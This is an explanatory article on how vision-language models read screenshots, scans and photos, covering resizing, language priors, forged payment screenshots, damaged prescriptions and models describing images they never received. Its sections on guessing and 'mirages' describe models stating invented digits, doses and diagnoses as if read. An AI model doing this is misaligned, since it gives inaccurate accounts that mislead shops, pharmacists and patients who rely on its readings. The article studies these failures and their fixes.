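# How vision-language models misread obscured text, unlabelled charts and forged screenshots

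## How a model turns a picture into a statement

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text or actions. The current models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Companies give them screenshots, charts, scanned documents and software windows, and use their readings to make decisions about refunds, payments and evidence. When a model operates a computer itself, its reading of the screen also affects what it clicks next. A model may fill in text that it cannot see, misjudge a value that a chart does not label, act on a deceptive or outdated screen, or mistake a forged picture for a real one.

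For example, a shop sells a laptop for $1,480 over chat. The customer writes that the money has gone out and attaches a screenshot of their whole desktop, with the bank's page open in a browser. The page shows "Payment successful" in large green text and, in small print below it, the amount, the shop's account number, a reference and the time. A model connected to the shop's chat must decide whether to release the laptop.

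### From pixels to words

The screenshot arrives as a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. Before the model processes the grid, software shrinks it if it exceeds a size limit, then cuts it into patches, small squares of pixels that the model treats as single units. In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, a patch measures 14 by 14 pixels, so it contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.

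The vision encoder, one part of the model, turns these patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers that the language part can use. In the common design, it multiplies each patch's pixel values by a table of weights learned in training, which gives one vector per patch. It then runs the vectors through a stack of layers, where each vector picks up information from the others. By the last layer, the vector for a patch with the left half of an "8" also reflects the right half in the neighbouring patch. The language part can only infer from these numbers that an "8" is the most likely reading, because the vector doesn't contain the character itself.

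Many models then reduce the number of vectors, because each one takes computing time. In Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image of 896 × 896 pixels is split into 4,096 patches, which the model averages down to 256 visual tokens. (A token is the unit a language model works in, usually a word or part of one; a visual token is the equivalent for part of an image.) Each visual token then represents a square of 56 × 56 pixels. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses less. Its "merger", a small network described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), turns each block of two by two vectors into one visual token. The merger also converts the vectors to the length that the language part uses for words. The language part then treats them like any other token in its context, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL.

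So the language part has two kinds of input in front of it, the visual tokens from the screenshot and the tokens of the shop's question, say "Has this customer paid for order 20318?" It writes the answer one token at a time. At every step it gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text so far and starts again. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, score a whole answer by adding up the logarithms of these probabilities, which comes to the same as multiplying them:

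$$P(a \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid x, q, a_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the image, *q* the question, *a<sub>t</sub>* the token at step *t*, and *a<sub><t</sub>* everything the model has already written. The model never looks up a character in the picture the way a program reads a database field. A reply such as "the reference number is illegible" is also a string of tokens, and it competes for probability with every plausible-looking number.

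### What resizing does to small print

If the customer has a 4K monitor, the screenshot measures 3840 × 2160 pixels. Anthropic's Claude models divide images into patches of 28 × 28 pixels, so the full screenshot would need 138 × 78 = 10,764 patches. Anthropic's *Vision* guide sets a maximum of 1,568 patches for its standard tier, which includes Claude Haiku 4.5, and 4,784 for a high-resolution tier that covers Claude 4.7 and later models. So on the standard tier, the screenshot is shrunk to 1456 × 819 pixels, which takes 52 × 30 = 1,560 patches.

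Each side is now about 0.38 of its original length (1456 / 3840). If the digits of the reference number were 12 pixels tall and 7 wide on the customer's screen, they are now 4.6 pixels tall and 2.7 wide, so each digit covers about 12 pixels instead of 84. A stroke one pixel thick shrinks to 0.38 of a pixel and blurs into the background. A 3 differs from an 8 in being open on the left, and in a shape less than three pixels wide, only the shade of a pixel or two shows that difference. A single patch of the shrunken picture covers 74 × 74 pixels of the original, enough for about three lines of print this size.

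In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) used computer-drawn eye charts to test how small text can be before models misread it. They found that most current models read clean digital text down to a height of about 5 pixels. In real-world video, with its blur and compression, reading began to suffer at around 20 pixels. The customer's reference number, at 4.6 pixels, is just below the 5-pixel limit for clean text. The comparison is rough, because models differ and Tang and Shin allowed each model only one look at the image. Letting a model zoom in and reread helps considerably, but on their degraded images it took between one and seven minutes per picture.

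Much depends on the model and on a setting that the shop's developer may never have thought about. OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels and lets developers choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra the level "high" allows 2,500 patches, while "original", which is also the default, leaves a screenshot of this size alone. Applied to the same screenshot, the two companies' rules give very different pictures:

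| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Patches | Height of a 12-pixel digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 1456 × 819 | 1,560 | 4.6 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 2105 × 1184 | 2,442 | 6.6 pixels |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2576 × 1449 | 4,784 | 8.1 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 3840 × 2160 | 8,160 | 12 pixels |

Google's *Media resolution* guide gives the limits for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 as about 1,120 tokens per image by default and 2,240 at the highest setting.

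The simplest remedy is to send a smaller part of the screen. Had the customer captured only the bank's window, at 1400 × 800 pixels, the image would have stayed at full size even on the standard Claude tier. Phone screenshots also fare better than desktop ones: one of 1170 × 2532 pixels shrinks to 725 × 1568 on that tier, and phones use more pixels for small print to begin with. A scanned page can shrink even when its sides are within the length limit, because it needs too many patches. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide gives the example of an A4 page of 1075 × 1520 pixels, which shrinks to 924 × 1307 for this reason.

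By default, Anthropic's interface shrinks an oversized image without warning, and the model gets no sign that a sharper version existed. Developers can ask the interface to reject such images instead. In the shop's case, the big green "Payment successful" remains easy to read after shrinking, but the details that would tie the payment to this order may not.

### The language prior

A model that cannot make out the reference number can still rely on what it learned from text. Its language part usually starts as a text-only language model. Qwen3-VL's developers, for instance, took a finished language model and first trained only the merger, keeping the vision encoder and the language model frozen, before they trained all the parts together. The language part therefore has a language prior, which is the probability it gives each next token without the image, or with *x* removed from the formula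 above. After "Payment" on a bank's page, for example, "successful" is likely even without the picture.

The prior can override clearly visible text. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, gave page images with deliberately garbled words to DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes pages from unusually few visual tokens. The model transcribed "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr", a scramble of "repeated", as "expected". The fewer visual tokens it had, the more it relied on the prior. DeepSeek-OCR is an extreme case because its makers built it to compress a page into as few as 64 tokens, but the finding matters for the shop because shrinking a screenshot also removes visual evidence that could have overridden the prior.

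Older software for optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into characters, is less prone to this. A traditional engine such as Tesseract finds the regions that contain text and converts them piece by piece, making little or no use of the passage's overall meaning. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) scrambled letters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text. The output of all five vision-language models they tested differed more from the text on the page than that of either of two traditional engines. They note that this is consistent with a tendency to correct odd text, but that the models could also simply be worse at reading unfamiliar strings of letters.

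The prior is worth keeping, and Tang and Shin count it among the strengths of vision-language models. A model can use the fact that "Nutrition Facts" on a label almost always precedes "Calories" to read a blurred package that a traditional engine can't. On a bank transfer, context predicts the headings well but is nearly useless for the digits of an account number, and some digit still always comes out as the most probable. The amount is worse still because the shop's question can bias the answer. If the question mentions that the order costs $1,480, "1,480" becomes a likelier answer before the model has used a single patch, and the model may give that answer even if the screenshot shows a blurry $1,430.

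Every answer thus combines image and expectation, and its wording does not show how much each contributed. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried to measure this by running three models on Greek pages, with and without the image, and comparing the probability of each written token in the two runs. A token that stays probable without the image depends little on the page. In olmOCR-2-7B, errors that replaced a whole word with another depended less on the image than errors between similar-looking letters. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the whole-word errors depended more on the image, so the same kind of error arose in different ways in the two models.

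This comparison needs the model's internal probabilities, so a shop that receives only the finished sentence cannot run it. Errors in the two ingredients are also connected. *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report content from missing or damaged parts of documents as if it were visible. It uses activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another to see what changes. The results suggest that the errors tend to start in the vision encoder and can then grow as the language part generates text.

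### Three questions about one screenshot

The shop has to answer three separate questions: whether the model read the picture correctly, whether the picture contains enough to answer what the shop wants to know, and whether the picture is genuine and current. Even if the screenshot is sharp and the model transcribes every digit correctly, that settles only the first question.

The shop wants to know whether $1,480 has reached its account for this order, and a screenshot can be perfectly legible without showing that. For QR-code payments on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, the Banco Central do Brasil requires a receipt to show the names, tax numbers and payment providers of both payer and payee, an identifier for the sale, the amount, a transaction ID, and the time of settlement to the second. If the screenshot is cropped to the amount and the word "confirmed", even a model that reads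 it perfectly cannot tell which sale it belongs to. The correct answer is then that the picture does not show whether the shop has been paid for this order.

Judging whether a picture is genuine is a separate task, and people fail at it too. In *Police issue warning over online sales* (2025), South Australia Police described buyers around Adelaide who met sellers of phones and cars in person and showed them a screenshot that appeared to show a payment through Osko, an Australian instant-transfer service. The high-quality screenshots included the seller's own account details. The sellers read them correctly, handed over the goods and never received any money.

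A screenshot can mislead even if nobody has doctored it. ROCU, the network of regional organised crime units in British policing, warns of an app that imitates a banking app and displays a payment that never took place. An unedited screenshot of that app would still show a false payment. A real receipt can also be out of date. The Brazilian outlet Congresso em Foco reported in *Banco Central diz que Pix parcelado deve ser lançado em setembro* (2025) that fraudsters showed sellers real receipts for *scheduled* Pix transfers, which the payer could cancel afterwards. Since April 2025 banks have had to label such receipts "Agendamento Pix" (scheduled Pix) and add a clock-and-calendar icon. A careful reader who can see the label can tell a scheduled payment from a completed one, but cannot tell from the picture whether the payer has since cancelled it.

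The model is no better off than the Adelaide sellers, and in one respect it is worse off. An image file can carry metadata, such as the time of capture and the device or program that made the image, but Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their models do not receive or process it. Anthropic also tells developers not to rely on Claude to detect fake or synthetic images.

The South Australian police advised sellers to check that the money was in their own account before handing anything over. A shop can have software do this check using structured data, which is information in named fields that a program reads exactly, such as a row in the bank's transaction records. A screenshot of the same row gives the software only coloured pixels to interpret. A Pix receipt shows the transaction ID in a line of small print, but the payment message between the banks holds the same ID in a field named EndToEndId.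 A program can compare that field with another record and get a match or a mismatch without using image patches or a language prior. Structured data isn't necessarily trustworthy, though, since a spreadsheet that the customer fills in is also structured data.

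## Blurred, covered and damaged text

Suppose a pharmacy receives a phone photo of a prescription, and a crease in the paper hides the character between "1" and "mg". The dose could be 10, 12 or 15 mg. A vision-language model could answer that the photo doesn't show the full dose, but it may well write "10 mg", just as it would if the digit were legible.

When a character in a dose is hidden, the model guesses it from the text patterns it learned in training (its language prior), unless it says that the dose is illegible. Training makes this kind of abstention unlikely because it rewards only correct answers, and a guess may be correct.

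### Why guessing pays

Take a grader that gives one point for the correct dose and zero for anything else, including "the dose is illegible". If the model's best guess is right with probability *p*, the expected scores are:

$$E[\text{guess}] = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p \qquad\qquad E[\text{abstain}] = 0$$

If 60% of such prescriptions are for 10 mg, guessing "10 mg" scores 0.6 points on average. Even a random guess among ten digits averages 0.1, which is still more than zero. Guessing also scores higher with partial credit. If a grader counts correct characters and two digits of an eight-digit account number are missing, leaving them blank scores 0.75, while filling them in at random scores 0.775 on average. Training that makes high-scoring answers more likely will therefore teach the model to guess missing text.

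If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, a guess scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 4 points, the model should guess only when it is more than 80% sure, and the 60% guess loses one point on average. A pharmacy would set the penalty far higher, because a wrong dose can injure someone and a call to the doctor takes a few minutes.

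In *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) blame this incentive for the fluent but wrong text that models produce from damaged pages. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also point to earlier stages of training, where developers have few damaged documents with clear annotations and generally assume that text is readable when they teach models to follow instructions.

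The usual tests do little to correct this. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) points out that the designers of popular document benchmarks, such as DocVQA and OmniDocBench, did not set out to check whether a model copies text as written or silently corrects it. Many benchmarks also consist mostly of clean scans in modern language. Higher scores on them may partly reflect a better command of language, according to *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents. (CER is the character error rate, the number of character edits needed to correct a transcript, divided by the length of the true text.)

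There is some evidence that a model's internal vectors contain a usable warning that it is guessing rather than reading, even when its written answer leaves that warning out. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that take these vectors as input, to predict when the model should abstain from a question about text in a picture. The probes reached an average accuracy of 0.825.

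Asking the model how sure it is works less well. *Know What You do Not Know* tested three models on corrupted images and found that they estimated their own uncertainty less accurately as the corruption got worse. The wording of a request can also matter. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* found that newer and larger models handle ambiguous images better but still tend to follow instructions strictly, which often leads them to make something up. A request such as "Give the dose in mg" may lead a model to invent a dose it can't read.

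### Invented values and overlooked damage

KIE-HVQA, a benchmark by He and colleagues, measures guessing on damaged documents. It has 400 test items based on identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents. For each question, the researchers found the answer's characters in the image, then blurred or covered some of them.

They also needed to know which characters were still legible, so they cut out each damaged character and showed it on its own to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. A human expert settled any disagreement between the two models. Isolating the characters was sensible because a model's language prior is almost no help in guessing a character without the surrounding text.

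To answer well on this benchmark, a model should copy the clear characters, copy and mark those that are damaged but recognisable, and leave a gap for the rest. In the researchers' example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered "e" and a fully covered "t" and "i". The model should mark the "e" as damaged and leave a gap for the "t" and "i", even though any English reader could fill them in.

When asked for the carbohydrate per 100 g on a nutrition label, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 54.1 g, but the digit after the 5 was covered and the model had invented the 4. When asked for the sodium on a nutrition label, GPT-4o answered 224 mg. It read the partly covered middle digit correctly as 2 but didn't indicate that the digit was damaged. He et al. call this unrecognised degradation. It does no harm on this label, but whoever receives the answer can't tell that one of its digits needs checking.

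The benchmark scores an answer by its similarity to the correct one. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, divides by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from one. Shown as percentages, the averages across all documents were:

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
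| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| InternVL3-38B | 13.1 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| He and colleagues' trained 7B model | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

GPT-4o's scores are implausible, since they would mean that it misreads three quarters of clear characters but does better on unclear ones. The benchmark requires a model to sort characters by legibility as it reads, and part of the low scores probably comes from this format, which was unfamiliar to every model except the one trained on it. The published table also gives identical figures for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models in every column. This looks like a copying error, and it leaves the gain over the untrained 7B model uncertain. All the commercial models in the table are from 2025 or earlier.

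Comparing versions of the trained model is more informative, since format matters less there. The score on unclear characters was 44.2 when He and colleagues rewarded only the clear ones, and 61.3 when they rewarded clear characters, unclear characters and the final answer together. The model handled damage much better once damage counted in its reward, as the expected-score argument predicts. The fully trained model stayed within two points of the model it started from on three ordinary OCR tests, so the training made it little worse, if at all, at reading undamaged text.

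### Tracing the error inside the model

Hwang and colleagues built the DocHallu benchmark to study perceptual hallucination. It contains 2,671 pairs of documents, each with an original and a damaged version, which lets the researchers compare what a model writes with and without the evidence. Every model they tested reported content it could not have seen, and did so more often for numbers than for words. Spelling limits what can fill a gap in a word, so "pay_ent" has one sensible completion, while any of ten digits could complete "4_1".

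For the prescription, their activation patching would first run the model on a flat copy that clearly reads "15 mg" and store the vectors that each component produces. It would then run the model on the creased copy, where the model writes "10 mg". Finally, it would run the model on the creased copy again, but replace the output of a single component with that component's stored vectors from the flat copy. If the model now writes "15 mg", that component carries the information that was missing.

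Researchers usually measure this with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible token before it turns them into probabilities. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the measure is Δ, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of the wrong one, and the effect of a component is

$$IE = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$$

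If Δ is 4 on the flat copy, −2 on the creased copy, and 2.5 after patching, the component's effect is 4.5. The two copies differ by 6, so restoring this one component recovers three quarters of the drop in Δ caused by the crease.

The swap also works in the other direction. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) applies it to pictures that contradict general knowledge, such as a blue strawberry. The researchers copy vectors from a run in which the model answers from the picture ("blue") into one in which it answers from prior knowledge ("red"), and vice versa. They then count how often the answer flips.

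Patching on DocHallu pointed to the vision encoder, which is partly what one would expect. If you replaced the encoder's entire output with its output from the flat copy, the language part would receive exactly what an undamaged picture gives it. But the result does suggest that a more careful language part can't solve the problem alone, because the character is already missing from its input and it can only detect the gap.

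Screening answers for invented content after the model has written them helps somewhat. When Hwang and colleagues used a language model to do this, users' exposure to invented content fell by 36% on average and by 88% in the best case.

### When the letters are in plain view

Other models besides DeepSeek-OCR also replace clearly visible text with a more familiar word. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called TextTrap, which uses photos of signs edited to change "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa". The models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL".

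They then collected 1,730 samples of real-world text that is hard to predict from a language prior, such as isolated numbers, fragments of words and rare strings. On this benchmark, called TextHalu-Bench, GPT-4o scored 45.3 out of 100 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 43.2, while people scored 96.8. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 48.3, slightly higher than both models. The samples include photographs with low contrast and partly hidden text, so the language prior doesn't cause every error, but people read the same photographs almost perfectly.

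Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention, the weights that set how much each vector draws on each of the others. At every layer of the language part, they compared the probabilities of the wrong and correct tokens. In layers that directed more attention to the part of the picture containing the text, the wrong token was less probable relative to the correct one.

Their fix uses this finding and requires no retraining. It estimates where the text is, picks the layer that attends to it most, and mixes that layer's vectors into the final layer at a weight of 10%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score rose from 48.3 to 53.8 and a second model's from 46.5 to 50.6, while a third model, which was worse at reading text, gained only 0.6 points. Fully replacing the final layer's vectors made results worse. Prompting the second model to look at the text regions before answering raised its score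 by only 0.3 points.

When Liang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-OCR pages of random letters, each 600 to 700 tokens long, it got only about 27% right at the smallest of three image settings and 64% at the largest. It read "qUtjpy" as "u'qtippy", which isn't a word either but is easier to pronounce. Reference numbers and transaction IDs resemble random strings more than words, so models may misread them in the same way.

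### How much blur newer models can take

The models in these studies are now old. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 18 systems, including more recent ones, on OCR-Robust, a benchmark from June 2026. Of its 812 images, 482 are documents, receipts, screenshots, handwriting and similar text. The benchmark distorts each image in five ways: a blur like textured glass, motion blur, a wavy deformation, a shift between the colour channels, and snow. Each distortion has three strengths, for 15 conditions in total.

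They report the share of its normal accuracy that a system keeps on average, and the share it keeps in its worst condition. Multiplying the second share by the normal accuracy gives the last column here, for the 482 text images:

| System | Correct on undamaged images | Share kept on average | Correct in the worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 98.6% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | 79.1% | 99.8% | 74% |
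| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7% | 96.1% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 91.1% | 60% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 with Gemini 3 Flash | 65.2% | 93.8% | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 54.2% | 90.3% | 42% |

Most of the distortions barely affected Gemini 3 Flash, a clear improvement on what the older studies suggest. GPT-5.2 lost about 15 percentage points in its worst condition. Many errors on undamaged images occur because the questions require several steps of reasoning as well as reading. Under the same distortions, results were clearly worse on the other 330 images, which were charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

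Having a separate program read the text first didn't help. When PaddleOCR-VL, itself a small vision-language model, extracted the text and passed it to Gemini 3 Flash, the pair did worse than Gemini 3 Flash did with the image, probably because the extraction lost information. Cheng and colleagues tried only one such program, though.

OCR-Robust provides little evidence about how models handle hidden characters. Cheng and colleagues left heavy pixelation out of the main test because it made text unrecognisable, so a good reader could still make out most of the damaged text. They also told the models to output only the answer, and counted anything but the right answer as wrong. A model that said a receipt was illegible would have scored the same as one that invented a total. The high scores show that newer models read blurred text better, but not how they behave when the text is impossible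 to read.

Two kinds of damage together can also reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. In a small trial with GPT-5.1, pixelation plus snow cut accuracy from 61.6% to 49.0%, almost twice the loss from the two effects added together. Other combinations did less harm than their sum. Tests of single effects may understate how badly models misread images with several kinds of damage, such as a creased receipt photographed in bad light.

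An average error rate can hide a rare but severe failure. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) tested systems on the script used for Hindi and found almost no difference between ten of them on clean text. Under blur, DeepSeek-OCR's average character error rate rose to 111.8%, while the rates for the Qwen models and EasyOCR, a traditional engine, hardly changed. (The rate can exceed 100% because invented characters count as errors.) DeepSeek-OCR was still the most accurate system on a typical page. Its average was so high because it got stuck repeating itself on 2 to 3% of samples, in one case producing 71.6 times as much text as the page contained. A simple length check can catch this kind of failure, but not a plausible misreading such as a wrong dose.

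Traditional OCR engines do poorly on the blurred and shadowed phone photos that clinics use to digitise reports, according to Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues (2026) in *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives*. Returning to traditional OCR therefore isn't a general solution. Its advantage is that it often turns an illegible passage into gibberish, which people and programs can spot.

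### Teaching a model to mark its doubts

Guan and colleagues let the model keep guessing but trained it to put tags around the words it is likely to have got wrong. According to Paper Notes' summary of the work, *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, a tag depends on whether the transcription is reliable, so the model should leave a blurred word untagged if it can complete it correctly from context. KIE-HVQA instead requires the model to mark a damaged character even if it reads it correctly.

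Grading then becomes a matter of counting. Precision is the share of tagged words that are in fact wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that the model tagged. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The researchers first had Qwen2.5-VL-7B transcribe damaged pages, then compared its transcripts with the true text and put tags around the mistakes. They trained the model on these tagged transcripts, mixed with clean examples to protect its accuracy. This taught it to mark the places where it tends to make mistakes. Without this training, the next stage failed almost completely, with an F1 of 0.009, because the model hardly ever produced a tag that could earn a reward.

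That next stage was reinforcement learning on 107,520 images, with a method called GRPO. The model writes several transcripts of the same page, and each earns a reward. Transcripts that beat the group's average become more likely in future, and the others less likely. The reward for a transcript was

$$R = \max\{0,\; (1-e) + \lambda\, \eta\, e\, F_\beta\}$$

Here *e* is the transcript's error rate, and *F*<sub>β</sub> is a version of the F1 score with an adjustable balance between precision and recall. The first part, 1 − *e*, rewards accuracy. The second restores some of the points lost to errors if the tags are in the right places.

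Setting the factor λ to 0.9 keeps the model from making errors just to tag them. Suppose a transcript has an error rate of 10%. It scores 0.90 without tags and 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.99 with perfect tags, while a transcript with no errors scores 1. Tagging an error therefore raises the score, but reading the word correctly raises it more. If λ were 1, a perfectly tagged error would score the same as a correct reading. When Guan and colleagues set λ to 1, the F1 score rose to 0.811, but accuracy fell from 0.839 to 0.767 because the model had begun to make mistakes so that it could tag them.

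The factor η is normally 1 but is halved if the transcript's length is far off, because the model could otherwise earn credit for text it left out. Setting β to 0.5 weights precision above recall, which discourages needless tags. With β at 1.2, the model tagged so much that precision fell sharply and F1 dropped to 0.558.

Guan and colleagues tested the result on Blur-OCR, a set of 2,048 artificially damaged pages with text from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books:

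| Model | F1 of the tags | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, doubts taken from its token probabilities | 0.410 | 0.840 |
| Five models compared with each other | 0.491 | 0.826 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to tag | 0.685 | 0.839 |

The training barely reduced accuracy, and afterwards a small open model flagged its errors far better than much larger commercial models did at the time. But its recall was only 0.620, so it left 38% of its wrong words unmarked. Together with the F1 score, this implies a precision of about 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the words it tagged were correct.

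At an accuracy of 0.839, a 1,000-word page has roughly 161 wrong words. The model would tag about 100 of them, along with about 30 correct words, so about a quarter of the tags would be false alarms. Someone who checked every tagged word would still miss the other 61 errors. About 7% of the untagged words would be wrong, compared with 16% of all words on the page. That is a useful gain for a digital archive, but it is unknown whether it carries over to doses and account numbers, because the test pages contain ordinary prose, where context helps the model far more.

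### What happens to the dose

The pharmacy's software accepts any dose between 5 and 20 mg. A model trained in the usual way writes "10 mg", and the software accepts this, stores it and prints a label. If the doctor wrote 15, the patient gets two thirds of the prescribed dose. The stored value looks like any other, so nobody has a reason to go back to the photo.

A model trained by Guan and colleagues' method might write "10 mg" with tags around the 10. The software can be set to leave a tagged field empty and send the photo to a pharmacist, who calls the doctor. The guess may still help the pharmacist ask the right question, but it is never printed on the label. If the dose was 10 mg after all, the unnecessary call takes a few minutes.

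This works only if the software is built to handle the tags. Many programs extract a number by discarding everything that isn't a digit, which would remove the tags and leave the same 10 as before. Leaving a gap can be more dangerous. The written rules for He and colleagues' reward specify a space in place of an unrecognisable character, and a program that ignores spaces would read "1 mg", a tenth of the dose or less. The range check would catch this error here, but not for a drug that also comes in 1 mg tablets. An explicit marker, like the one their model wrote when transcribing the nutrition label, avoids this problem as long as the software rejects any dose that contains one.

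A program can catch most wrong guesses in some account numbers, unlike in a dose, because they include check digits, which the bank calculates from the other digits. If a single digit of an international account number (IBAN) is covered, it is still better for the model to mark it as unreadable than to guess. A program can then try all ten digits in that position, and only one will pass the check. If the model fills in the wrong digit without marking it, the check fails but doesn't show which digit is wrong.

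A dose has no check digits that would expose a misreading. If 60 of 100 creased prescriptions were for 10 mg, the model that always guesses 10 mg would get the other 40 wrong. If tags flagged 62% of those errors, as they did with the wrong words on Blur-OCR, about 15 patients would still get the wrong dose with no warning to the pharmacist. The pharmacy would need to confirm every dose read from a photo, tagged or not, until someone has measured how often the tags miss a wrong dose.

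## Answers about pictures the model never received

The pharmacy's photo may also never reach the model. If the upload fails and the software sends only the question, "What dose does this prescription give?", the correct reply is that no photo arrived. Many models will describe a prescription anyway and give a dose.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models answer questions about pictures they never received. The Stanford team wrote 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates, handwriting and satellite views, and sent them to models without any picture. GPT-5 then checked each reply, which counted as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor showed any doubt.

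On average across the categories, the GPT, Gemini and Claude models the researchers tested produced mirages over 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342". When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The companies' chat apps detected the missing picture more often than the programming interfaces did, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" brought the apps' mirage rates to similar levels. Business software could easily add such a line even when the upload has failed.

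In a separate trial, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a non-existent chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide and photo of a mole, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered them. The trial covered only one model, and the team told it there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have pushed the answers towards disease. Inventing a normal result is also dangerous. In the main test, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a chest X-ray that didn't exist and found nothing wrong.

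### Benchmark scores without the images

A mirage can be right by luck, as "10 mg" would be for 60% of the pharmacy's prescriptions. Asadi and colleagues therefore ran four models on six image and video benchmarks with the images removed, and calculated how much of their accuracy they kept:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

On MicroVQA, a multiple-choice test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions (43.8%) correctly without seeing the images. It scored 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its score when they were removed. The team reports that models kept 70 to 80% of their scores on average.

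This ratio makes models seem to rely on images less than they do, because it also counts lucky guesses. The questions from VQA-RAD, a set of X-rays and scans, need only a yes or a no, so a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them still keeps 50/70, or 71%, of its score.

For three of the models, the researchers also removed every question that at least one of the three had answered correctly without images, and looked at the accuracy on the rest:

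| Benchmark and model | Correct without images | Correct with images | Correct with images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
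| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

By these counts, Gemini 3 Pro kept 47 to 55% of its score when the images were removed, well below the reported average. On MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, it gained more points from the images than it scored without them, although Asadi and colleagues report that every model on every test scored more without the images than it gained from them.

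The clean-up removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark, partly through luck. If three models pick at random from MicroVQA's five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the questions. The clean-up also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. So although accuracy on MicroVQA fell to roughly the 20% expected from guessing, this doesn't prove that the models can't interpret microscope images.

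The team trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the benchmark's held-out test, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model can't diagnose anyone. It had learned which answers tend to be correct in this set of questions, from practice that the radiologists hadn't had. A hospital that chose a model by its ReXVQA score could therefore have selected one that can't process X-rays.

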